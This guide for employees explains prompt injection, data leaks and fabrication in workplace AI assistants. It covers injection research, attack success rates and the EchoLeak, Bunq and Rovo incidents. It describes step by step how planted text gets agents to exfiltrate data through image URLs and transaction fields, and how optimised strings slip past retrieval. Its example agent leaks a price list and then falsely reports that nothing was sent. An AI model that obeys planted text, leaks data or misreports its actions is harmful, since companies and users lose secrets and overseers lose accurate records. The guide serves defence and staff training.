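# Prompt injection, data leaks and fabrication in workplace AI: what staff need to know to work safely

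## What workplace AI systems read, reach and do

A workplace AI assistant answers employees' questions and drafts text for them, often with access to company data such as email, files and customer records. A large language model (or "model") writes the text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything it has received so far. Ordinary software around the model fetches documents, keeps track of the conversation, checks permissions and, in some products, carries out actions. An assistant that can act, for example by sending email, changing records or running code, is called an agent.

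Agents are fairly new as office software. Jeremy London, an engineering director at Keeper Security, told ReversingLabs, another security company, that most early applications of language models were simple chat windows or single-step tools. By 2026, he said, the typical system had lasting memory, could access files and could work through several steps with varying independence. An agent may act on a wrong answer before anyone sees it, whereas a wrong answer in a chat window does no harm until somebody acts on it.

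### One request from start to finish

When a purchasing clerk types "summarise this week's supplier emails", the software places instructions from the product's maker ahead of the request. These instructions set the model's role and limits, and the clerk never sees them. The software also adds descriptions of the available tools, such as searching a mailbox or creating a draft, and sometimes passages of company policy. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, calls this material hidden context. According to SC Media, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden text and to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

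All the text a model receives for one task is its context. So far the context holds the maker's instructions and the clerk's request, but no emails. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. Instead, it writes a search request in an agreed format, which the surrounding software recognises and runs through a connector, a link that lets an assistant read from or act in another system. (Staff may see the abbreviation MCP, for Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such links.) The search results depend on the connector's permissions. If it uses the clerk's login, the assistant can reach everything the clerk can open, including old shared folders the clerk has forgotten.

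The software copies the matching emails into the context. The clerk wrote only five words, but suppliers, or anyone posing as a supplier, may have written thousands of the words in those emails. The emails are outside material, which means any text, image or file that someone outside the organisation could have written or altered. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools, the maker's instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and earlier conversation all arrive in one stream, with no enforced boundary between the trusted and untrusted parts. A model can therefore treat a sentence in an email as an instruction.

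Next the model writes the summary, again by prediction. Having the emails in the context makes an accurate summary far more likely, but no step checks each finished sentence against the emails unless the product's designers have added one.

If the clerk also asks the assistant to chase late deliveries, the model again only produces text, this time a request to send a message, and the software sends the message from the clerk's account. The software may first show an approval prompt, which asks the clerk to consent to the action. The result of each step goes back into the context, and the model continues from there. The clerk sees a question and an answer, but Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one request can turn into "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes".

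Some assistants also have memory. The software saves notes from one session, such as a supplier's usual contact, and adds them to the context of later sessions. Text from an email can therefore remain in memory after the email is gone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a planted instruction that gets into memory affects every later session that reads from it.

### Three failures, and how they combine

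Prompt injection is an attack in which text makes a model act against the intentions of the people who deployed or use it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material the system reads while working, such as an email or web page, so the attack can affect a user who has done nothing unusual. The text doesn't have to be visible on the screen, and Respan lists images, audio tracks and stored memory among the places it can be found.

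A data-boundary failure happens when information reaches people, systems or companies that aren't allowed to see it. OWASP calls this sensitive information disclosure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it typically starts when users accidentally put personal data, financial data or login details into a model, and the system later exposes them to somebody else. This can happen without an attacker. When an attacker does move information to someone who isn't allowed to have it, security staff call it exfiltration. Information can also leak without appearing in the model's answer. Respan lists logs and the text that a model passes to its tools among the possible routes.

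Fabrication, often called hallucination, is output that presents something false or unsupported as fact, including invented sources and false claims to have finished work. OWASP classes it as misinformation, a broader category that also includes incomplete and misleading output. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide to the list on a Taiwanese IT forum, describes a summariser that invents a passage. The summariser uses no permissions and calls no tools, and the harm is done as soon as somebody believes the passage.

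All three can occur in the clerk's mailbox on the same morning. One email comes from an address that resembles a real supplier's. The sender has included an instruction for any AI system that processes the message to reply with the company's current price list. The agent finds the list in a folder that half the company can open and sends it to the outsider. It then gives the clerk a summary stating that every supplier has confirmed its dates and that no messages went out. The planted instruction is prompt injection, the reply with the price list is a data-boundary failure, and the false summary is a fabrication. The fabrication does further harm because it leaves the clerk with no reason to check the sent folder.

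The agent in this story could send email, although writing a summary doesn't require it. OWASP calls this problem excessive agency, meaning the system has more functions, permissions or independence than the task requires. Respan gives almost the same example, an extension that only has to read a mailbox but can also send from it. Eric describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with the attacker's ways in on the outside, the harms at the centre and amplifiers in between. Excessive agency is mainly an amplifier. With it, a model that would otherwise only have written something wrong can send data out of the company.

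### Why jailbreaking is a separate matter

Jailbreaking is an attack by the user, who tries to get past a model's own rules, for instance to obtain advice that the maker has trained it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may be a stranger who has never had an account on the system.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection* (2025) quotes an earlier OWASP definition that says it is, one in which the attacker's input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols. The 2026 edition, in Respan's paraphrase, places jailbreaking within direct injection only. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct techniques, though each can be used to help carry out the other. IBM's distinction is more helpful for staff because the two problems call for different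 habits. A rule against jailbreaking covers employees' own behavior, but it doesn't protect an employee who follows it from prompt injection.

A model's record of refusing dangerous requests is weak evidence that it will resist planted ones. Emailing a price list, as in the example, is ordinary business, and no general rule of conduct forbids it. The request is wrong because of who made it, and the wording alone may not show that.

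### What practitioners fear and what the records contain

It is harder to establish how often the three failures happen than how they work. One large attempt is OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications 2026*, published in early August. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For this edition, ReversingLabs reports, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built programs called classifiers to sort them into categories. About one in seven records lacked enough detail to classify, which left 6,639.

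The practitioners' vote still supplied three-quarters of the final weight, and the incidents one quarter. The project leaders wanted to keep a single noisy year of data from overriding the collective judgement of hundreds of people. The incident data can shift an entry by a tier when it differs widely from the vote, but it cannot reorder the whole list. According to Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine, the four entries closest to office work ranked as follows.

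| OWASP entry | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Practitioners' vote | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First | Outside the top ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | High | High |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | High | High |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom | Near the top |

The other six entries mostly concern the people who build and run these systems. They include tampered components, poisoned training data and runaway computing costs.

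Misinformation shows the widest gap on the list. Invicti, which sells security testing, suggests that many teams still judge the risk by how people used models a few years ago, when a wrong answer stayed in the chat window. In its example, a developer's AI assistant reports a security flaw that does not exist and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. This explanation is plausible, but the kinds of cases recorded may also contribute to the gap. A database of AI harms tends to collect wrong answers that had visible consequences, and a vulnerability database collects flaws in software products. Neither is a sample of ordinary office work, so an employer cannot use the ranking to estimate what share of its own summaries contain errors.

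Prompt injection ranks first in the vote but would not make the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the OWASP document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this account, the count is low because organisations already spend money and effort on defence, and the danger would become apparent if they stopped.

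Other remarks from the same circle partly conflict with that explanation. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now unavoidable and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route. If the defences are that weak, they can hardly be the whole reason for the short list of incidents. Limits around the model may prevent harm even when an injection fools the model itself. Attackers may also still find older methods easier, or victims may not notice the attacks. Some injections may be recorded by their effects, so one that ends in stolen data could easily be counted as a disclosure.

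Alternatively, practitioners may overrate the threat. Mend.io, a security vendor, does not go that far in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, but it gives the main reason to think so. It argues that people who work in security are attuned to risks that involve an attacker, while the most expensive failures in the incident record had none. The published method does not support the word "expensive", because it counts incidents and does not measure their cost. Mend.io's point about the voters' focus on attackers is still fair.

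Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, notes that Wilson, who co-led the new edition, is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. In its announcement of the list, OWASP (2026) welcomes new sponsors, including the security companies WitnessAI and Evoke Security. None of this shows that the vote is wrong, and people who sell defences are often the ones who see the attacks.

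The incident data cannot show whether the threat is weak or well defended against, because either would leave few public records. Telling them apart would require knowing how many attacks people attempt, how many the defences stop, and whether organisations with poor defences suffer more than careful ones. The OWASP count does not include the number of attempted attacks. Tests in which researchers deliberately attack a system can measure how often an attack works, but not how often anyone tries it on a purchasing department.

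Whatever the answer, OWASP's central recommendation is that developers design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, and stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. An assistant that can read supplier emails but not send any would have kept the price list inside the company, whether the request came from an attacker or the model's own mistake.

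## Why AI systems obey planted instructions, and how often attacks succeed

A language model receives trusted instructions and outside material as one stream of text. Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers found a reliable fix. That fix doesn't work for language models, so their makers publish attack success rates instead of announcing that the problem is solved.

### Why the database cure does not carry over

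Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a query, someone can type SQL into a surname box and the database will run it. Security staff call this SQL injection. Programmers prevent it with a "parameterised query", which sends the query and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a surname, whatever it contains, and doesn't run it as SQL.

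Language models do not separate instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In a database, running an instruction and storing data are different operations, but a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a recruiter's tool tells a model to score each CV against the job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve the application. The model uses both lines to predict what comes next, and nothing in how it works gives either line authority over the other.

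David C suggests that developers think instead of a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using authority the outsider lacks, on the outsider's behalf. An accounts clerk who can release payments is in much the same position when someone with no access to the bank account sends a forged form from the "finance director". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check who sent a request before acting on it. A model has no dependable way to make that check, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

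Like OWASP, David C therefore wants developers to limit the damage. They should assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools can do, and consider not using a model for any job where that risk is intolerable. Nobody can show that a model will never obey planted instructions, in the way a programmer can show that a parameterised query will never run the surname as a command. A system without that guarantee may still behave correctly 999 times in 1,000, but the only way to find out is to measure it.

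### How a model mistakes one speaker for another

The software labels each part of the context to show whether it came from the maker, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Makers then train the model to follow the user and to treat tool results, such as web pages and emails, only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, examined whether models rely on those labels.

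The researchers wrapped copies of the same passages of ordinary web text in different labels, so only the label could cause a difference in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from that activity. The probe can then score any new text. A high "Userness" score means the model's internal activity resembles what a genuine user label produces.

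Next, Ye and colleagues put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside the label for tool results. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the four models they examined, when it should have dropped to about zero if it depended only on the label. Text that sounded like a user still registered as a user despite the label, which they call role confusion.

To test whether the confusion leads to successful attacks, the researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page on a computer that also held a file of simulated passwords. The page contained a planted command to send the file to an outside site. The researchers kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different wrappers, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose almost steadily with the command's Userness score, from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest.

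Some wrappers might be more effective for reasons unrelated to Userness and also happen to score higher on it. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the source that each wrapper named. A different experiment comes closer to showing cause. The planted text imitated the model's own private reasoning and argued for granting a harmful chat request. It worked 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time after another model rewrote it to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

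All 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The probes covered that model and three others of 20 to 120 billion parameters, because a probe needs access to a model's internals and the makers of the leading commercial models don't give it. The forged-reasoning attack needs no such access, so the team also tried it on commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family from 2025. Against agents, ordinary planted commands succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. With forged reasoning added, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%. Newer models may well resist this attack, but the low rates for ordinary commands did not predict how vulnerable the tested models would be to it.

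Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may ignore a planted command, which helps in interpreting every figure below. The model may correctly treat the web page as information, in which case rewording the command shouldn't matter. Or its training may have included many similar attacks, in which case a reworded command may get through. The researchers conclude that current defences mostly work in the second way.

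### Routine wording succeeds where blunt commands fail

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested this with wording alone. Their agent held a made-up secret code and was told to send it only to one trusted address. Its task was again to summarise a web page. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so nothing could leak. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean version of the page and tried to leak it when it read the altered one.

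The researchers first tried ten kinds of overt attack, including direct orders, hidden text, fake policy notices and urgent messages from supposed IT auditors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leaked nothing in 200 trials. The researchers then rewrote the request to look routine. The page described the secret as a routine value that the summary needed to be complete, or gave the attacker's address a name resembling the trusted one. Across eight versions, including one left in plain wording for comparison, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials. Two of the versions worked every time.

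The gap appeared in five of the six models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and small downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The exception was a small downloadable Mistral model, which already leaked in 26% of the overt trials. All six are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages don't show how often attacks would succeed against a current product. Rahman and Kim also tested the ChatGPT product, which resisted the attacks in all 48 trials. They could not tell which part of the product stopped the attacks, and with so few trials, the true success rate of the attacks could still be as high as 7.4%.

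The finding about wording is likely to hold true for longer than the percentages. Five paraphrases of one successful page had success rates from 0 to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked. Inventing a new approach was much harder, and thirteen new ideas failed in all 130 trials. A page that already works is therefore an attacker's most valuable asset, and it is easy to copy.

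A written order to keep the secret made little difference. GPT-4o leaked it in 31.9% of the paperwork trials with the order and 38.1% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. A longer order that listed forbidden actions and banned passing on the secret "in any form" reduced leaks to zero, but the rate was 48.8% when the same order lacked those three words. Typing "keep this confidential" into an assistant's instructions therefore probably gives little protection.

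### What filters and training can do

The simplest filter blocks known phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. David C warns against relying on such a filter because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

A filter works better when it uses a second model as the judge. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini only to decide whether a page contained a request for a secret. It flagged all 80 paperwork attacks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. The same model had leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials when it was acting as an agent, so looking for an attack seems to be easier than noticing one while doing another job. The researchers call their result an upper bound because they had told the judge exactly what to look for.

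Filters on outgoing messages have a similar limit. One version searched everything the agent sent for the secret, but it failed when the planted text asked for the secret in disguised form. An improved version could undo several disguises and stopped all of them, but it missed every attempt that used a simple letter substitution it hadn't been built to undo.

Extra training has also helped against the attacks it was designed for. Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to ignore planted commands. The untrained model obeyed a standard planted command in all 20 trials, while the trained model never did. Against the paperwork attacks, the trained model still leaked in 32.5% of trials, though SecAlign trains models for text tasks, not for agents, so the comparison is a little unfair. Ye and colleagues also point out that a model that learns to treat every request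 to upload a file as suspicious will start refusing those requests from its own user.

Some current products combine several of these defences. Anthropic's system card for its Claude Opus 5 model, which reports the model's tests and known risks, describes a combination called auto mode. A scanner inspects emails, pages and other tool results before the model acts on them, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. An attack has to get past both layers, which helps most when they have different weaknesses. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. More would get through if the same wording tended to fool both layers.

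### How often attacks succeed on recent models

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions and with a stated number of attempts. The conditions affect the rate at least as much as the model does.

The broadest comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in planting instructions for AI agents. It built its test with model makers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. The attacks are competition entries that worked on several models, and their goals include stealing data and making payments. Anthropic reported results from the first version of the test in the Opus 5 card. Its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives results from a larger version, which went from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. Anthropic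 itself ran the browser tests in the table.

| Test | Model | Defences against injection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, first version | Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan, first version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | 3.1% on one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan, enlarged | Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0.4% on one attempt, 4.8% within 15 |
| Gray Swan, enlarged | Claude Fable 5.1 | Off | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
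| Gray Swan, enlarged | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unknown | 9.2% within 15 |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | Off | 3.70% of attempts |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | Off | 2.64% of attempts |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | Auto mode | 0% |

Opus 5's second result on Gray Swan's test is about twice its first. The main change between the two was to the test, which added new scenarios and attacks, so a figure such as 2.0% applies to a particular model against a particular set of attacks. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other companies' models in the enlarged test. Against most of the others, between 24% and 53% of attackers succeeded when given 15 attempts.

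Anthropic has an interest in its own models coming first in the table, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Anthropic also left its injection defences off, while rival models ran through their public services with whatever protection those include. The later card leaves out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because such models tend to do worse. The enlarged test therefore measures how well a model resists attacks that people wrote for other models.

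OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results differently. Higher scores are better, and the attacks are ones the company already knew. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 1.000 on attacks arriving through connectors and 0.910 on stronger attacks through web search and function calls (requests to other software). If the score is the share of attacks resisted, as it appears to be, about 9% of the stronger attacks succeeded. On 3 August, OpenAI added harder tests using a model it had trained to invent attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in emails, pages and files succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. Users' own attempts to override Sol's instructions succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

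Gray Swan's test ranks the same three models in the opposite order. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's August figures might conclude that the cheapest model was also the safest. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, so these three are no longer its newest models.

On Anthropic's browser test with defences off, VentureBeat reported that the attack success rate fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The rate then fell to 3.70% for Opus 5. GPT-5.1 scored only 0.649 on OpenAI's connector test, but results from different tests can't be compared directly. For example, Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier browser test. That doesn't mean Opus 4.8 was four times worse, because the attackers and web pages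 were different.

### What repeated attempts add

At 0.2% per attempt, an attack on Opus 5 fails 99.8% of the time. If 15 attempts were independent, like rolls of a die, the chance of all of them failing would be 0.998 to the power of 15, or about 97.0%, so at least one would succeed about 3.0% of the time. Gray Swan's figure is 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even if the true rate per attempt were 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, the result would be 2.2%. The difference is much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, where independent attempts at 3.1% would give about 38% and the reported figure is 20.0%.

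So the attempts aren't independent, probably because some tasks are far more vulnerable than others. For example, if 6% of attacks succeeded on one task in thirty and none succeeded on the other twenty-nine, the average success rate would be 0.2% per attempt. After 15 attempts on each task, the vulnerable one would have about a 60% chance of being compromised, which makes the overall rate 2.0%. The real pattern is surely messier, but this simple one reproduces both published numbers.

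Even when the average is 0.2%, the risk in a particular job may therefore be many times higher. In the enlarged test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer through its screen, looking and clicking as a person would, and in none when it worked through software tools.

The number of successful attacks also depends on how many are attempted. At a 0.2% success rate, 5,000 attacks as strong as those in the test would produce about 10 successes. The newer estimate of 0.4% for Opus 5 would give 20, and the rate for Fable 5.1 would give 5. These averages hold whether or not the attacks are independent, but the successes would probably come in clusters. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If similar assistants summarise it, its wording will probably work on many of them or on almost none. One company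 could therefore see no successes in a year while another sees all ten in a morning.

This calculation applies only to attacks as effective as the Gray Swan entries, which had already beaten several models. A crude command planted in a junk email would succeed less often, and a page written to target one product might succeed more often.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test runs the same list of attacks against every model. It takes few resources and makes models easy to compare, but a model can score well by resisting only familiar attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the result of each attempt and tries something different. Ye and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which human testers routinely reached 100% attack success against models with nearly perfect scores on standard safety tests.

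Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which improves through practice. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, Shade practised on 14 scenarios and then attacked each one 200 times. It succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. In coding tasks, however, a version of Shade with longer training raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same coding scenarios, or to 18.21% with the scanner switched on.

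Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, with conditions that favour the attacker more than real ones do. It argues that real attackers don't know how their target has set up its system, and that repeated attempts increase the chance that somebody notices. This is reasonable, but it applies less well to standard office products, because an attacker can buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on that account without alerting the target. The attacker still wouldn't know the victim's own settings, connectors and files.

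The browser test that recorded no successful attacks was closer to a test of fixed attacks than it first appears. Anthropic called the 129-scenario test adaptive in the Opus 5 card, but in the later card it explains that testers developed the attacks in the 110-scenario version against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then ran them on the newer ones. The test was also small. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real browsing, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. In September, OpenAI added a similar caution to the GPT-6 Astra card about a different set of safety tests, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

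### "May never be fixed" and "nearly solved"

Optimism about prompt injection has serious support. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", a remark Willison (2026) republished in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a stronger claim in its title, but explains that the result of zero successful attacks depends on auto mode. David C, however, thinks the weakness may never be removed completely, and OpenAI conceded as much in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

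The two sides are mostly answering different questions. David C's claim is about whether anyone can guarantee that planted text will fail, and a low success rate is not a guarantee. The stronger version of Shade is good evidence for his view, since it raised a low success rate to a very high one without any change to the model. "Nearly solved" is a claim about how often attacks work in practice. The evidence supports it for Anthropic's browser products with auto mode on, against the attacks testers have tried so far, but not for AI assistants in general. Many companies use other models, most of which fail far more often on the same Gray Swan test.

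The chance that any one planted instruction succeeds can be very low when a good model has its defences on. But it is still high enough to matter for an assistant that reads thousands of outside messages, particularly one that can also send or delete things.

Staff can't judge the risk from the name of the product. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always runs the scanner, but the published browser result of zero successful attacks applies only with auto mode on, and Anthropic gives no browser figure for the scanner alone. The name of the model can also mislead. If a separate safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as touching on hacking or biology, the system may pass the request to an older model. In the browser test with defences off, 29 attacks succeeded against "Fable 5.1", but an older model had taken over the session in 21 of them.

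## How planted instructions reach a business and cause losses

A model can follow a planted instruction without causing a loss. For a loss to occur, the instruction must first reach something the assistant reads, and information or money must later leave the company. The full path has four steps.

1. The text gets in. An outsider writes it into an email, a web page, a document, a payment reference or anything else the assistant can read.
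2. The system retrieves it. While working on somebody's request, the software copies the text into the context.
3. The system acts on it. The model treats the text as an instruction and produces an answer or a tool request that serves the attacker.
4. Information or money leaves. Data reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it, or an employee or agent pays the wrong account.

If any step fails, the attack doesn't cause the loss. Reports of attacks often cover only some of the steps, so a headline about hidden instructions in emails may mean that somebody stole a company's files, or only that somebody sent the emails.

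### EchoLeak, from one email to a leak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace how the attack got past each of Copilot's defences.

The attacker first emailed an employee. The email had no malware or attachment for a spam filter to catch. Microsoft also ran a classifier to detect prompt injection, which would have flagged an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions. This email read like an ordinary business request to the employee, so the classifier didn't flag it.

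Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a work question, such as one about a project. Copilot searched the employee's emails and files for relevant material, found the attacker's email, and placed it in its context alongside confidential documents. The employee didn't need to open or even notice the email.

Copilot then followed the planted instructions. Because it couldn't send emails on its own, the instructions were to write the most sensitive details in its context into a web address in its answer. When a browser requests a page or picture, it sends the whole address to the server, which normally logs it. If the address includes a contract price, the server's owner can read the price in the log.

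Copilot's software was supposed to remove outside links from answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them. The attacker would still have needed the employee to click the link, so the planted text made Copilot present the address as a picture, which the chat window loads automatically. The window accepted pictures only from approved sites. The attacker's site wasn't approved, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address it received. The chat window requested the picture through Teams, which passed the request, including the secret, to the attacker's server.

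The employee saw an answer with what looked like a broken image. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the answer contained no clue to the cause. Security staff call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to make a mistake, such as opening a file or following a link. The victim only has to use the assistant normally.

Reddy and Gujral describe the flaw as critical. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral write that the changes reportedly include options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These options make Copilot harder to attack, but it may miss something useful that a supplier wrote.

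Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind. The product it targeted was in real use, with more than 10,000 businesses having adopted it by mid-2024, but the only people known to have carried out the attack are the researchers who reported it.

### Payment references, web forms and uploaded files

Anyone can email a company, so email is an obvious route for planted instructions. Strangers can also write in many other fields of a business system, though few employees would think of them as messages.

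Planted instructions can reach a business through the description on a bank transfer. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test by their security company, Blue41, on Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent a customer €0.02 and put the planted text in the description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the software fetched the transfer along with the others. The assistant then displayed a false request to confirm the customer's identity. The attacker only needed to be able to send a small payment, without malware or access to the customer's phone.

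The assistant didn't have to send any data out, because a customer who believed the message might hand over their login details themselves. The message was believable because it appeared in the bank's own app and could mention genuine transactions.

Bunq's existing filters against prompt injection would have caught a crude command, but this description looked much like normal transaction data when a filter checked it alone. Blue41 suggested giving the assistant fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links and watching for unusual answers. Blue41 and Bunq then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the problem. The same weakness could affect a business whose assistant reads bank statements, support messages or notes in customer records.

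Strangers can also plant instructions through a public web form. If a company connects its enquiry form to an agent, whatever a visitor types in the comments box can enter the agent's context. In April 2026, security researchers described attacks that used public forms to target agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. The attacker doesn't need an account with the company, or even an employee's email address.

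Sometimes an employee uploads the planted instructions. Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo, works across Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2026, describes a user who finds a guide online, uploads it and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. The guide contains hidden instructions. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as the user asked, but it also adds the contents to a web address on the attacker's site and opens it, which sends the data to the attacker. If the user returns to the chat later, it shows suggested ticket updates and no trace of the leak.

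The attack still worked when the company had switched off Rovo's web search. That setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but still let it open a web address, which was all the attacker needed. An administrator could easily have assumed that the setting kept Rovo off the internet.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May, received a case number and wrote twice more. It published on 5 August, saying it had heard nothing further and Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix as of 8 August. It also questioned PromptArmor's "zero-click" label, since the user has to give Rovo the poisoned material. PromptArmor's stronger point is that Rovo opened the attacker's address without requiring approval.

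Another security company, Varonis, had found a different way into Rovo. A signed-in employee only had to click a specially written link, which opened the assistant with the attacker's text already entered as a request. In the test, Rovo leaked a private key for another piece of software from a Confluence page. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July, and the person who reported it received $6,000. This wasn't indirect prompt injection, because the text arrived as the user's own message, so even a model that ignored every instruction in documents and emails could have obeyed it.

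According to The Hacker News, both Rovo attacks reached only data that the victim already had permission to see. That may still be a lot of data if the victim is an employee who has accumulated access over years.

### Whether the assistant finds the planted text

Many researchers assume in their demonstrations that the assistant will retrieve the planted text. Rahman and Kim, for example, told their agent to summarise the page that contained the attack. In an ordinary company, a planted email is one of many thousands, and the assistant may never read it.

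Assistants often use an embedding model to choose what to read. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the user's question too, compares it with every stored document and copies the closest few into the assistant's context. A document containing an order to steal a file isn't much like a question about travel expenses, so the search should not select it.

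In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested in January whether software would retrieve planted text from 11 standard collections of documents, including news, finance and scientific abstracts. The software retrieved the five closest documents for each question. Planted text that the researchers had not specially prepared was never among them, whatever the size of the collection or the length of the question. This is reassuring about crude attacks and helps explain why a planted instruction could sit in a company's files for years without effect.

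The researchers got around this obstacle by adding a short string, as few as ten words or word fragments, just to make the planted text resemble a chosen question. A program found the string by trial and error, using scores it calculated from a commercial embedding service. With OpenAI's service, this cost as little as $0.21 per question. The planted text then reached the top five almost every time, across all 11 collections and eight embedding models. The defences the researchers tried did not reliably keep it out.

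The attacker in this study plants one document and cannot see the company's other files, which is realistic. But the attacker must be able to query the embedding model that the company's system uses, and must choose a question that somebody will ask. The second condition is fairly easy to meet in an office. Chang and colleagues use the example of a question about submitting travel expenses, which somebody in most companies will ask sooner or later.

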